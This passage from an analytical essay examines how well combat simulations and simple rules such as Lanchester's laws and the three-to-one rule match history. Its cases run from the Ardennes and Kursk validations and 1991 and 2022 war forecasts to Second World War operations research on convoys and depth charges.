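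Bauman concluded that the similarities supported the model's credibility, and Lawrence of the Dupuy Institute calls the result fairly good. That seems right for the German advance, but the results are poor for the counteroffensive and for most equipment losses. They are also weak evidence of how the simulation would handle reserves in a different campaign, since Bauman specified when and where the reserves arrived.

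He proposed several changes, including a breakthrough posture and slower movement after a long advance. He also suggested making attackers less lethal, with a larger reduction the more they outnumber the defender. That last change would probably have improved the fit to the Ardennes, where the simulated Allies inflicted too many casualties when they attacked. But it would also have used evidence from one campaign to make extra troops less valuable in every later study of what a bigger force would achieve.

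Bauman wrote that without a test on another campaign, retuning the model this way "begs the question" of whether the changes improve its predictions more widely. He planned to use Kursk for that test. The agency's *Kursk Operation Simulation and Validation Exercise Phase II* (Bauman, 1998) provided a statistical record of the battle and left the simulation to a third phase. But according to Lawrence's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases*, nobody has ever used the Kursk database to validate a simulation, and the agency no longer uses the model.

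### Could the mismatch be chance?

Some analysts object to this kind of test because the Ardennes campaign happened only once. If the Germans had attacked a hundred times from the same positions, the results would have varied, and we do not know whether the real one was typical. A good model might therefore fail the test and a bad one might pass. Bauman accepts that he had a single sample from an unknown range of outcomes, though he expects totals for a whole theatre to vary less than the results of individual battles.

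Running the simulation many times gives a partial answer. If STOCEM were right about both the average result and the role of luck, the real campaign would be like one more run added to the 16 simulated ones, with a 1 in 17 chance (about 6%) of having the lowest figure on any one measure. The Allies had actually lost 631 tanks by the twenty-eighth day, 77 fewer than in the lowest simulated run. This could be chance, especially as Bauman compared many figures and some were bound to fall outside the simulated range.

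The artillery losses are harder to explain as bad luck. The simulation produced almost none, so the randomness built into the model could hardly account for the loss of 195 guns. Even if the German breakthrough was a freak event, a model that claims to cover the range of possible campaigns should occasionally produce one, and this one could not. The objection therefore excuses small mismatches but does little to excuse large ones. Anyone who relies on it must also give the model little credit for its matches, because the position of the front on the eighth day is a single outcome too.

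Lawrence replies differently in the Dupuy Institute's *Battles versus Campaigns (for Validation)*. He concedes that the objection might apply to a test on a single battle, but notes that these campaigns lasted for weeks and contained hundreds of fights. His institute has divided the German offensive at Kursk into 192 division-level engagements. Its Kursk database also gives about 900 daily results for individual divisions, and its Ardennes database gives over 2,000. In Lawrence's view, Bauman never really tested ATCAL or COSAGE, the programs that supplied the losses, because he compared only the overall results.

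This is a good argument for testing the parts. Someone who ran ATCAL on each of the 192 engagements could find out whether it goes wrong mainly in, for example, attacks on prepared defences or fights with many tanks. But 192 engagements from one campaign are much weaker evidence than 192 from different wars, because they share weather, commanders and equipment, and a division that loses badly in one engagement is weaker in the next.

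The usual formula for the effective number of independent cases is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between the model's errors in any two of them. If ρ is only 0.1, the 192 engagements provide about as much information about the model's average error in other campaigns as ten independent ones would. Nobody has measured ρ for this case, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective number of cases. For some questions there is only one case, however much detail the data include about divisions. The Ardennes campaign, for example, had only one decision about when to begin the general counteroffensive.

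### The Dupuy Institute tests its own model

Lawrence's institute had already tried the approach he recommends on its own model, the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model (TNDM). It gives every weapon a score, adds up each side's scores and adjusts the totals for factors such as terrain and defensive posture. It then predicts the winner, the advance and the casualties from the ratio of the two totals. In 1996 the institute ran the model on 76 battalion-sized engagements that nobody had used to build it, 23 from the First World War, 23 from the Second World War and 30 from after 1945.

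Insiders conducted the test. David Bongard ran the model, and his colleague Lawrence wrote up the results. They were open about what they did, so readers can see how much they intervened. Bongard multiplied all First World War casualties by four because he knew from experience that the model needed this adjustment. Nobody had documented the rule, and Lawrence let it stand.

They also ran every engagement twice, the second time with a combat effectiveness value, which measures how well one side's troops fight compared with the other's (Lawrence and Bongard 2019, *Validating A Combat Model (Part III)*). The model calculates this value from battlefield results, including casualties and the distance advanced, so the second run already uses some information about the kind of result it is supposed to predict.

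The first test was whether the model picked the right winner. *Validating A Combat Model (Part VI)* (Lawrence, 2019) lists failures in 12 of the First World War engagements, about half the total. In one of these, a night attack, the model predicted that the attacker would make no progress and would lose. The attacker did make no progress, so the disagreement was over how the database scored the attacker's mission. The model did better on engagements after 1945, with 8 failures in 30.

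One of those eight was Tu-Vu, where Viet Minh forces attacked a Moroccan garrison during France's war in Indochina. The Dupuy Institute reports that the attackers won but lost 1,200 of their 7,000 men, while the defenders lost 250 of 420. The model predicted that the defenders would win, with the attackers losing 208 men and the defenders 140.

The other test compared the model's casualty predictions with actual losses, and the predictions were often far too low. The model noticeably underestimated losses in 20 of the 30 engagements after 1945. The Dupuy Institute describes how Lawrence looked for patterns in the errors and added two corrections. For battles shorter than four hours, he multiplied casualties by four divided by the length in hours, so that the model predicts as many casualties for a one-hour battle as for a four-hour one. He based this on seven First World War engagements,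 after an earlier formula had failed. He also multiplied both sides' casualties by 2.5 if either side had what he called a "casualty insensitive" system, meaning an army that cares much more about its mission than about its losses. That number came from seven battles against the Japanese.

After these corrections, the predicted losses for attackers were within five percentage points of the actual losses in 60% to 75% of the engagements, depending on the period. For defenders, Lawrence allowed an error of ten points, and 55% to 75% of the predictions fell within it. These margins are wide. A prediction that an attacker would lose 4% of its men counts as good even if the attacker lost 9%.

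The 2.5 multiplier has some support because it also worked on data it wasn't derived from. Lawrence expected it to be too high for other armies, but was surprised to find that it fit 15 engagements after 1945, most of them involving communist forces in Vietnam. However, he decided which armies to call casualty insensitive after seeing which ones had unusually high losses. The multiplier is also crude. At Tu-Vu, it would raise the predicted losses to 520 attackers and 350 defenders, which is still less than half the real figure for the attackers and 100 too many for the defenders.

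Lawrence expected critics to call the corrections fudges, and he planned to test them on a fresh set of engagements. Until someone does that, the uncorrected predictions are the better guide to how the model would do in a new battle. For a "what if" question, the planner would also have to know in advance whether the enemy was casualty insensitive, which is easier to judge after a battle.

### Three critiques

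Long before these tests, people inside and outside the Pentagon had complained that combat models rested on too little evidence. The Dupuy Institute quotes a 1972 survey for RAND, the American research organisation, which found that most military models and games drew on very little basic research. Their designers had filled the gaps with official doctrine, expert opinion and their best guesses.

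Stockfisch's *Models, Data, and War* (1975), also written for RAND, examined the numbers used in models of conventional war. These included firepower scores, like the 20 points for a tank in Bracken's study of the Ardennes, and estimates of what shells do to their targets and how much ammunition armies use. Stockfisch wanted field tests and other empirical work to supply better data, because a more sophisticated model would not help if its inputs were guesses.

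Five years later the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, took up the same title. By then, the GAO reported, the Defense Department was spending about a quarter of a billion dollars a year on quantitative studies and using them to help justify weapons that cost hundreds of millions or billions. GAO's *Models, Data, and War* asked for a way for decision-makers to tell whether a result rested on scientific fact or on somebody's judgement expressed in numbers, rather than for better data. The TNDM's First World War multiplier shows why. Bongard may well have been right to multiply by four, but a reader who saw only the casualty figure would not know that three quarters of it came from his experience.

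The harshest criticism came in 1991, when Davis and Blumenthal wrote in *The Base of Sand Problem* that the department's whole approach to developing and using combat models was "fatally flawed". They had each reached this view separately. The sand in the title is the weak knowledge of combat underneath impressive software. They asked the department to change how it managed modelling and to support serious research into warfare itself, which no test of a finished program could replace. ARCAS partly supports their argument, since Bauman could show that STOCEM lacked a breakthrough but still needed a theory of breakthroughs to add one.

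### What the official rules require

The US Department of Defense (DoD) first issued written rules for checking its models in 1996. The current version, DoD (2024), requires verification, which checks that the program does what its designers intended; validation, which checks its accuracy for a specific intended use; and accreditation, which is an official decision that the model is acceptable for that use.

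For the intended use, the analysts have to specify the class of problem, how they will run the model and which outputs they will use. An official might reasonably approve STOCEM for estimating how far an offensive would get in two weeks and refuse it for planning hospital beds, but nobody could accredit it simply as a good model of war. The analysts also have to record the version, data sources, known limitations and acceptance criteria.

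This framework is sensible, but it sets no minimum accuracy and does not require a comparison with real battles. Validators compare the model with a "referent", which the DoD defines as a codified body of knowledge about the thing being modelled. Military doctrine could arguably qualify. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a model represents foreign forces properly. The rules describe estimates of uncertainty as a useful supplement. They also list trade-off studies, which are "what if" questions, as an example of an intended use, but a match with history supports only the baseline run.

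Other parts of the department have updated their own rules. A December 2024 manual covers models used in operational and live-fire testing of weapons, and the US Army's *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation* (2025) revised the Army's policy on all three steps and set up registries of models. These rules don't show how often people follow them. In 1996 Lawrence wrote in the Dupuy Institute's newsletter that most combat models used in the department had not been validated. The following year he listed those that had, including one tested on the 1940 campaign in the west and another on a single tank battle in the 1991 Gulf War. His institute sells the kind of historical research he says the department needs, so he isn't a neutral judge, and his claims are three decades old.

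When validators have no suitable historical battle to compare a model against, they often ask experienced officers whether its results look plausible. This can catch absurd results, such as an army that loses half its men every day and keeps fighting for a month. But if the designers built the model from doctrine and expert opinion, reviewers with the same training will tend to find it plausible whether or not it is true. An expert might also reject a correct result because it is surprising.

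Another common check is sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see how much the answer changes and so shows which numbers are worth measuring carefully. It usually leaves the model's structure fixed, though. In the earlier battle of 1,000 against 700, the square law gives 714 survivors, and making the Red fighters 10% more or less effective changes that to 679 or 748. Switching to the linear law changes it to 300. An analyst who wants to know how uncertain the answer is has to vary the law as well as the numbers.

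Historical databases avoid relying on opinion, but they contain mistakes. In 1997 the Swedish researcher Niklas Zetterling checked some of the TNDM's Italian battles from 1943 against German archives, and the Dupuy Institute published his findings. The compilers had apparently assumed, wrongly, that German corps and armies had their own artillery, which exaggerated German artillery strength by about 100%. Lawrence accepted the correction and added that the Germans left many lightly wounded men out of their casualty reports, while the Americans and British counted theirs.

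The artillery mistake matters because the model calculates the quality of troops from their results. If the database lists twice as many guns as an army had, the model rates its soldiers too low for the result they achieved. Dupuy's calculations had already rated German troops in Italy as better than American and British ones, and Zetterling thought the real difference was larger. Anyone who used the original rating to estimate how a German division would have fought with more guns would have started from a value partly produced by a clerical error.

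## Predictions of who wins and at what cost

Reproducing a campaign day by day is hard for a model, and many planners only want to know who will win and roughly how many casualties there will be. Those predictions are also easier to check, because checking them requires only each side's strength, its losses and the winner, which historians have compiled for hundreds of battles.

### Does the larger army win?

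The Dupuy Institute has sorted 564 battles from 1600 to 1973 by who won and which side had more men. The table below assumes that the institute's force ratios are always attackers divided by defenders.

| Attacker's numbers | Attacker won | Defender won | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the defender's or larger | 278 | 130 | 68% |
| Smaller than the defender's | 89 | 67 | 57% |

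Someone who always bet on the larger army would have been right 61% of the time, and someone who always bet on the attacker, 65%. Attackers won 66% of the 1,637 battles in a larger Australian collection that Nigel Perry analysed in 2011, though the two collections share many battles.

Troop numbers mattered more in some periods than in others. In the battles of 1937–45, attackers won 76% of the time when they had at least as many men as the defenders and 44% when they had fewer, although they had fewer in only 18 battles. Between 1967 and 1973, when most of the battles involved Israel and its neighbours, outnumbered attackers did better, winning 77% of the time compared with 61% for other attackers.

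Having more men could matter a great deal and still predict the winner badly, because a commander with the smaller army usually attacks only if he has some other reason to expect success, such as surprise or better troops. For the same reason, a commander cannot use the table to work out how another division would change his chances.

Janice Fain, a physicist at the consulting firm CACI, studied both casualties and winners in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (1977). She used 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44, most of them two or three days long. She expected Lanchester's laws to work better for these short engagements than for long campaigns, where armies spend much of their time not fighting. Attackers won 34 of the engagements and defenders 23, with 3 unclear, and the force ratio predicted the winner poorly. It did just as poorly for the battles of 1618–1905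 that D. Willard studied in 1962.

The casualties were even more awkward for the theory. When losses are small compared with the armies, the square law implies that

Blue's casualties / Red's casualties = (r/b) × (Red's numbers / Blue's numbers).

Under Lanchester's square law, doubling Blue's army should halve its casualties relative to Red's, while under the linear law it should make no difference to that ratio. In Fain's engagements, doubling a side's relative size was associated with about 1.5 times as many casualties relative to the enemy's. Willard's estimates range from 1.2 to 1.8 times, depending on how he divided up his battles. He remarked that for Lanchester's framework to be valid, troops would have to become deadlier as they suffered casualties.

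The force ratio, based on head counts, accounted for only about 7% of the variation in Fain's casualty ratios. She replaced the head counts with estimates of combat power, which adjusted for terrain, weather and posture, and sometimes for morale and leadership. The relationship now ran in the expected direction but accounted for only 9% of the variation.

Fain also cited a more encouraging 1970 study of Korean War battles, which she wrote with colleagues. They made the simulated units follow the tactics of the real ones and predicted casualties during the fighting to within 1–13%. But their method forced the model to match the record at the beginning and end of each battle, which left little room for error in between.

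### When armies stop fighting

Lanchester's examples usually run until one side has nobody left, but real armies retreat or surrender long before that. Weiss (1966), in *Combat Models and Historical Data*, studied battles of the American Civil War and built a model in which the chance of winning depends only on the share of its men each side can lose and keep fighting. He found limited use for Lanchester's equations and thought real battles differed so much from theory that nobody was likely to find the right equations by conjecture alone.

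The breaking point can change the winner even if the square law is exactly right. Blue wins the earlier battle of 1,000 against 700 if both sides fight to the end. But suppose Blue will retreat after losing 10% of its men and Red after losing 30%. When Blue is down to 900, Red has √(900² − 510,000) men, or about 548. Red has lost only 22% by then, so Blue retreats first and Red wins.

Historians can work out when an army gave up, but forecasters have to guess when one will, because troop and weapon counts don't show it.

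### The three-to-one rule

Military writers often repeat that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. The historian Hew Strachan calls this profoundly misleading in an essay that the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reprinted in its *Documentation 4.4* (2024). He points out that commanders have very rarely had such an advantage. Nobody is sure where the rule came from. Some trace it to the Prussian army, but Strachan thinks it more likely that somebody extrapolated it from Lanchester's calculations.

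If so, they added an assumption, because Lanchester's equations don't distinguish attackers from defenders. If an attacker needs three times as many men to break even, each defender must be nine times as effective as each attacker under the square law, or three times as effective under the linear law.

Fain's estimates vary with the defender's position. In fortified positions, defenders caused losses at almost three times the attackers' rate. If both sides followed the square law, attackers would then need to outnumber defenders by about 1.7 to one (√3). Against prepared positions and hasty defences, attackers caused losses at the higher rate. Fain thought the two sides often followed different laws, so these comparisons are rough, but they don't support a single ratio for every attack.

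In 1989 the political scientist John Mearsheimer and the modeller Joshua Epstein argued about the rule in the journal *International Security*. Mearsheimer defended it as a rule of thumb for breaking through at one point on a front, with the ratio based on fighting power and not just numbers of men. Epstein objected that attackers had often won with much less than the rule requires. Mearsheimer's version is more sensible than the usual one, and a simple count of soldiers can't refute it. But it is hard to test, because an analyst who adjusts each side's fighting power after seeing the result can usually make the ratio fit the rule.

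A 1958 US Army manual applied the rule to casualties as well. In one reading, attackers with a three-to-one advantage should lose one man for every three the defenders lose, and attackers with a five-to-one advantage should lose one for every five. The Dupuy Institute's *Methodologies* finds little sign of this pattern in battles before the First World War, though it says the rule may not apply to battles that old.

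Even so, model builders have treated the three-to-one rule as evidence. A 2017 report on the Combat Adjudication Service, a program for US military training, lists four cases used to check that the program's results looked plausible. Three came from the wars with Iraq, and the fourth, as the Dupuy Institute reports, was the rule itself. Checking a model against a rule of thumb doesn't test it against history, particularly when the battles don't support the rule.

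### Measuring the power of states

Political scientists who compare whole countries usually use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. The capability ratio between two countries is one country's score divided by the sum of both scores.

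Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested this ratio on militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. The ratio predicted how these disputes ended barely better than random guessing. They then built a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, from the same underlying data. To do so, they filled in missing values and combined the predictions of several machine-learning models (Kenkel and Carroll, replication data).

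The new score predicted outcomes about ten times better than the capability ratio, but the ratio predicted them very poorly. If the ratio removed 1% of the error left by simple guessing, for example, the new score would remove 10% and leave 90%.

When Carroll and Kenkel repeated 18 published analyses with their own measure in place of the standard one, the fit usually improved, including in out-of-sample tests. In another case, the new measure led them to conclude, contrary to the original researchers, that conflict is always most likely when the state that benefits least from the existing arrangement has far more power.

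Because the old and new measures used the same data, the improvement must have come from combining the numbers better. Population and steel output contain more information about who wins than the standard formula uses. But even if a score predicts the outcomes of disputes well, a government can't use it to work out the effect of building more steelworks.

*Deficiency of Disparity* also criticises broad measures such as CINC and national income. Its cases include the Russo-Japanese War, Afghanistan and Ukraine, where it argues that readiness, doctrine and the ability to project power were decisive. All three are famous upsets, so they can show that the measures sometimes fail but not how often.

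### How armies use their forces

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle gives the best-known explanation of why numerical strength predicts results so badly. He argues that modern weapons are so deadly that an army's survival depends mainly on how it uses its forces. Attackers have to use cover, spread out, and advance in small groups while other troops fire to suppress the enemy. Defenders have to conceal themselves, arrange their positions in depth, and keep reserves. An army that uses these methods loses far fewer men to the same weapons, and without them it can waste a large advantage in numbers.

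One of Biddle's cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when the British attacked near Caen with massive bomber support and far more tanks than the Germans had. They lost several hundred tanks without breaking through. Biddle argues that they failed because the Germans had a deep defence with reserves behind it, while the British tanks advanced in dense, exposed formations with too little infantry.

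Biddle also used a simulation to test how 73 Easting, a tank battle of the 1991 Gulf War, could have gone differently. In the real battle, American troops destroyed a much larger Iraqi force with almost no losses. When the simulated Iraqis prepared their positions properly and had warning of the attack, American losses rose sharply, even though the weapons were the same. Losses also rose when he took away some of the Americans' technology. He concluded that the one-sided result required both better American technology and Iraqi mistakes.

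This account is plausible and fits the poor record of the force ratio. But like any other counterfactual, the changed runs at 73 Easting can't be checked against a real outcome, because nobody fought that battle against well-prepared Iraqis. Skill is also much harder to measure before a war than after it. In 1990 many commentators described the Iraqi army as battle-hardened because it had just spent eight years fighting Iran.

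### The 1991 Gulf War

Before the American-led coalition attacked Iraqi forces in Kuwait, several analysts published estimates of American casualties. The actual total was 615, with 148 killed in battle and 467 wounded.

Epstein, then at the Brookings Institution, used his own attrition model to forecast roughly 3,000 to 16,000 killed and wounded, between 5 and 26 times the real figure. Press reports in September 1990 put the Pentagon's estimate, apparently from computer war games, at 20,000 to 30,000, more than 30 times the real figure. Trevor Dupuy, whose methods underlie the TNDM, expected fewer losses than most forecasters, but still too many. According to Biddle, most of the published forecasts were over ten times too high.

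Mearsheimer did much better without a simulation. In newspaper articles in January and February 1991, he predicted a quick victory with American losses below 1,000. Among other reasons, he argued that the Iraqi army was unprepared for mobile tank battles, that American crews were better trained and that the Iraqi air force was weak. These judgements, largely about skill, turned out to be right.

Every forecaster had to judge how well the Iraqis would fight, including those who then put the answer into an equation, so the results don't simply show that judgement beats modelling. Even the low end of Epstein's casualty range was far too high, but the range was a reasonable warning for a government that had to prepare hospitals, since running out of beds is worse than having empty ones.

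### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In the weeks before February 2022, most Western experts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly. *The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reviewed 181 pieces of prewar research and commentary. The usual forecast was that Russian troops would surround or take Kyiv within days and defeat the Ukrainian army within weeks. America's most senior military officer reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours.

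Instead, the Russians retreated from Kyiv after a few weeks. Later in 2022, Ukrainian forces drove them back from the area around Kharkiv and retook the city of Kherson.

Part of the mistake was in how the troops were counted. In the foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's report, Strachan gives the prewar figures as 900,000 active Russian troops against 209,000 Ukrainian, but newspapers put the Russian force on Ukraine's border at only 175,000. If all soldiers are equally effective, the square law predicts that 900,000 Russians would easily beat 209,000 Ukrainians, losing about 25,000 men. With 175,000 Russians, the same equation predicts that Ukraine would win with about 114,000 men left. Neither prediction is realistic, but changing the head count alone changes the predicted winner.

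Better troop counts would not have been enough to predict the outcome. Strachan says that Russia never achieved a local advantage of three to one. However, a 2022 study by Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, put the Russian advantage north of Kyiv at about twelve to one. If that estimate is right, the attack failed with four times the advantage required under the three-to-one rule.

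Cohen and O'Brien put much of the blame on what analysts left out. Prewar studies of the Russian military hardly mentioned corruption. They treated Russia's experience in Syria as proof of quality, although Russian pilots had flown little against serious air defences. Ukraine's army received much less attention than Russia's. British officers who had trained Ukrainian soldiers wrote reports on their work, but these went into a separate file and did not reach the people assessing the balance of forces, according to NIPP's reprint of Strachan's essay.

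Some historians are more forgiving of the analysts. Strachan notes that Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, starts from the unpredictability of war and judges them less harshly. Bret Devereaux, in *Collections* (2023), points out that Russia had more trained soldiers, more modern weapons and a huge advantage in aircraft. He adds that it is better to be surprised by an enemy's failure than by his success.

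That is good advice for a country preparing its own defence, but less so for one deciding whether to arm another country. World Politics Review reports that high estimates of Russian strength helped persuade NATO to station more troops in the Baltic states, a fairly safe response even if the estimates were wrong. Cohen and O'Brien argue that the same pessimism kept weapons from Ukraine before the invasion, because experts said the country would fall too soon for them to matter. A January 2022 article in *Foreign Policy* was headlined "The West's Weapons Won't Make Any Difference to Ukraine".

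That headline is a counterfactual claim, and there was little reason to trust the comparison because the baseline forecast was badly wrong. But few of these forecasts came from a numerical model, so they are better evidence about expert judgement and the figures experts rely on than about equations.

### Wrong equations or wrong inputs?

Rerunning a model after the war with corrected inputs is one way to find out why its forecast failed. If the error disappears, the equations may have been adequate for that war. If the error remains, the model's structure is wrong or the model still lacks something important.

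The Gulf War gives a rough example. Before the war, American officials credited Iraq with about 540,000 troops in and around Kuwait. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, a 1993 study for the US Air Force that Cohen directed, later estimated that there were only about 200,000 when the ground attack began. When a much stronger side B destroys a force R under the square law, its losses are approximately

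(r/b) × R² / 2B.

Overestimating R by a factor of 2.7 therefore makes the forecast of American casualties about seven times too high, or 2.7 times too high under the linear law. This error alone could explain the lower end of Epstein's range, but not a forecast of 20,000 or more, unless the forecasters also overestimated how well each Iraqi soldier would fight.

Even this division is unclear. Many of the missing Iraqis had deserted during five weeks of bombing. An analyst could call that a wrong input if the model covers only the ground war, or a gap in the model if it covers the whole war and should have predicted the desertions.

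Assumptions about the attacker's aims cause a similar problem. Russia sent columns down the roads to Kyiv, apparently expecting a quick political collapse, so a model that assumed a methodical invasion would have calculated the result of a different plan. Foreign aid also changed the later war, so the fighting of 2023 isn't a fair test of a forecast that assumed no aid. But aid doesn't excuse the forecasts for the first weeks, because Cohen and O'Brien note that the Ukrainians fought mostly with upgraded Soviet equipment then.

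Chance can make a forecast wrong even when its equations and inputs are right. Under the square law, a few lucky early hits can grow into a large advantage. In *Beyond Lanchester*, the analyst Brian McCue argues that the final result the law predicts is therefore one of the least likely. A forecast that gives a single casualty figure for an evenly matched battle will probably be wrong.

### The forecasts people remember

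The Gulf War and Ukraine are famous partly because so many forecasters were badly wrong about them. People rarely write long reports on accurate forecasts of predictable wars, so a list of well-known failures will make forecasting look worse than it is. Cohen has pointed to predictions from the past few decades that were too optimistic and others that were too pessimistic, but we can't calculate an error rate from a list of mistakes without knowing how many forecasts were made in total.

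Successful forecasts are also selected. Among a dozen forecasts of American casualties in 1991, one was likely to come fairly close whatever its method, and its author had every reason to remind people of it. Mearsheimer gave his reasons in advance, which makes luck a less convincing explanation, but his success covers only one war. Cohen and O'Brien's 181 pieces are a better sample than anybody's memory, though the two chose them after the invasion of Ukraine and looked mainly at major outlets and recognised experts. Some of those who had doubted the consensus were retired officers who had helped train the Ukrainian army, and they were not in that group.

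## Wartime operations research tested by changing practice

During the Second World War, analysts working for the British and American forces could sometimes test a model's changed run as well as its baseline run. They predicted what a change in practice would achieve, commanders made the change, and records from the following months showed the result. A forecast of who will win a war tests only the baseline run.

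This work became known as operations research. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, describe much of it from their own time in the US Navy's research group. Their first example is a queue of soldiers washing their mess kits, with two tubs for washing and two for rinsing. An analyst noticed that washing took three times as long as rinsing and suggested three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. That should have let 50% more men through per hour, and on most days the queue disappeared. It is easy to believe that the new arrangement was responsible, because little else was likely to have changed, whereas a great deal else was changing in the Atlantic.

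### Larger convoys

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys escorted by warships, and packs of German submarines (U-boats) attacked them. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who ran operational research at the British Admiralty from 1942, wanted to know whether large convoys were safer than small ones. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, his group found in two years of records that convoys of fewer than about forty ships averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5% of them, while larger convoys averaged 54 and lost 1.1%.

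Morse and Kimball explain the difference with data on North Atlantic convoys from 1941 and 1942. A pack sank about the same number of ships per attack whatever the size of the convoy, so each ship was safer in a larger one. If a pack sinks three ships out of 60 instead of three out of 30, each ship runs half the risk. Looking only at losses per attack would miss this benefit. Larger convoys also have less edge per ship for the escorts to guard, because doubling the number of ships in a convoy of the same shape doubles its area but lengthens its edge by only 41%.

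If losses per convoy had been exactly constant, the larger convoys would have lost 1.5% of their ships rather than 1.1%. Extra escorts may account for the rest. Morse and Kimball found that, roughly,

ships sunk per attack ∝ U-boats / escorts

U-boats sunk per attack ∝ U-boats × escorts

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the second by the first shows that the number of U-boats sunk for each ship lost rises with the square of the number of escorts.

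Suppose two convoys have six escorts each and a different pack attacks each one. If the convoys merge, the total loss falls to a quarter of what it was if only one pack finds them, and to half if both packs attack. Morse and Kimball add that these relationships do not hold for very small or very large numbers.

The authorities tried larger convoys, and Morse and Kimball report that the results justified the prediction. They say the eventual gain was much greater than predicted, because the Germans lost so many U-boats for each ship they sank that they stopped attacking North Atlantic convoys.

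There are other explanations for the extra gain. Blackett's group proved its case only early in 1943, and the battle turned suddenly that spring. Fisher's *Numbers are Essential* reports that the Allies destroyed 40 U-boats in May after averaging 14 a month from January to April. By then, according to the historian Colin Baxter, aircraft and escorts had radar that could find a surfaced U-boat several miles away in the dark, many escorts could locate U-boats from their radio messages, and codebreakers were again helping convoys avoid the packs. The Naval Historical Society of Australia considers this intelligence significant but less important than the fighting itself. Air cover also helped, and an account quoted in *May 1943* (Utopia, You Are Standing In It, 2020) says that about eight hours of it a day cut losses by a third.

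Better evidence for the convoy rule comes from the First World War. In *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, a republished series from the 1990s, Waters (2023) recalls being puzzled as a naval historian that Mediterranean convoys in 1918 had lost ships at exactly twice the rate of Atlantic convoys. A physicist, W. E. Dawson, told him that the loss rate should be inversely proportional to the number of ships in a convoy. Waters then calculated the average convoy sizes for the first time and found that they were 7.5 ships in the Mediterranean and 15 in the Atlantic.

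This was an out-of-sample test because nobody had used the 1918 records to derive the rule. It is only one comparison, and the two seas differed in other ways, but it doesn't depend on anything that changed in 1943.

But the rule depended on German tactics. U-boat commanders usually slipped into a convoy and picked their targets. If they had fired salvos into the convoy from outside the ring of escorts, a larger and denser convoy would have given their torpedoes more to hit. British analysts considered this danger at the time.

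### Shallower depth charges

Aircraft attacked U-boats with depth charges, bombs that explode at a preset depth. Crews couldn't change the setting in flight, so each squadron had to choose one depth for all attacks. Morse and Kimball say that some squadrons chose 150 feet because they expected submarines to be submerged. But a crew could not see a submarine at that depth, and an explosion there would only shake one near the surface. The squadrons then compromised on 50 feet.

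After a year of argument, analysts looked at where the submarines had been when they were attacked. In 40% of attacks the submarine was on the surface, and in another 10% part of it was still visible. Crews also aimed best in these attacks. The other submarines had already dived, so crews would probably miss them whatever the depth-charge setting. The analysts calculated that a setting of 25 feet would at least triple the average chance of success. Commanders adopted it and told pilots not to attack a submarine that had been under water for more than half a minute. Within a few months, attacks were more than twice as effective.

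The size of the gain varies a lot from one account to another:

| Account | Change in depth | Predicted gain | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse and Kimball | 50 to 25 feet | At least 3 times | More than 2 times |
| Baxter, on RAF Coastal Command | 100 to 25 feet, with bombs closer together | About 10 times | From 1% of attacks sinking a U-boat to 7% |
| HistoryNet | 75 to 25 feet | Not given | 5 times, "instantly" |

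E. J. Williams, a physicist in Blackett's group at Coastal Command, the part of the British air force that hunted U-boats, predicted the tenfold gain. He found that 215 attacks up to May 1941 had sunk only two U-boats. With only two sinkings, the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.4%, so the later rate of 7% could be only a twofold improvement.

Baxter doubts that the depth setting deserves most of the credit. The 25-foot setting came into general use only in the summer of 1942, just as Coastal Command was receiving depth charges filled with Torpex, an explosive about 50% more powerful under water. Blackett later wrote that captured U-boat crews believed the British had a new explosive, and that the British had in fact only changed the depth setting. Baxter points out that the crews were right about the new explosive, and that Blackett himself had pressed hard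 for Torpex. Baxter may be inclined to credit Torpex because he has written a history of RDX, its main ingredient, but his dates make it very difficult to separate the effects of the two changes.

Philip Joubert, the commander of Coastal Command, had expected at least 20% of attacks to sink a U-boat. When the figure stayed at 6 or 7%, he blamed the depth charge and asked for a bigger bomb, which sank one U-boat in 1943. The analysts thought the problem was poor aim. Crews believed they were missing by about 20 yards, but photographs showed most bombs landing about 60 yards ahead of the target. Training and tactics improved, and the success rate reached 30% between July and October 1943. A new bombsight followed in 1944, and by the end of the war the rate was over 45%.

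The analysts were almost certainly right to recommend a shallower setting. A depth charge could destroy a submarine only within about 20 feet, so one exploding at 50 feet could not sink a submarine on the surface. The before-and-after figures are much weaker evidence of how many extra sinkings the change caused.

### Searching the Bay of Biscay

U-boats based in occupied France had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic, and from early 1942 Coastal Command sent long-range aircraft to look for them. To compare one month with another, Morse and Kimball use the sweep rate, the area an aircraft effectively searches per hour:

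sweep rate = (sightings × area of the Bay) / (hours flown × U-boats in the Bay)

In the first half of 1942, the sweep rate over the 130,000-square-mile area was around 300 square miles per hour, a tenth of the theoretical maximum. Morse and Kimball attribute most of the shortfall to U-boats staying submerged by day, when most aircraft flew. This could account for a factor of five, leaving a factor of two for causes such as tired lookouts.

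Some aircraft then received searchlights so that they could use their radar to attack at night. The U-boats began spending more of the night under water and more of the day on the surface, so daytime crews saw more of them too. The Germans responded with receivers that could detect the radar, and by late summer the sweep rate had fallen to about a fifth of its earlier value. In 1943 the British switched to a shorter wavelength that the receivers couldn't pick up, and by midsummer the rate had recovered. That autumn, new German receivers lowered the rate again.

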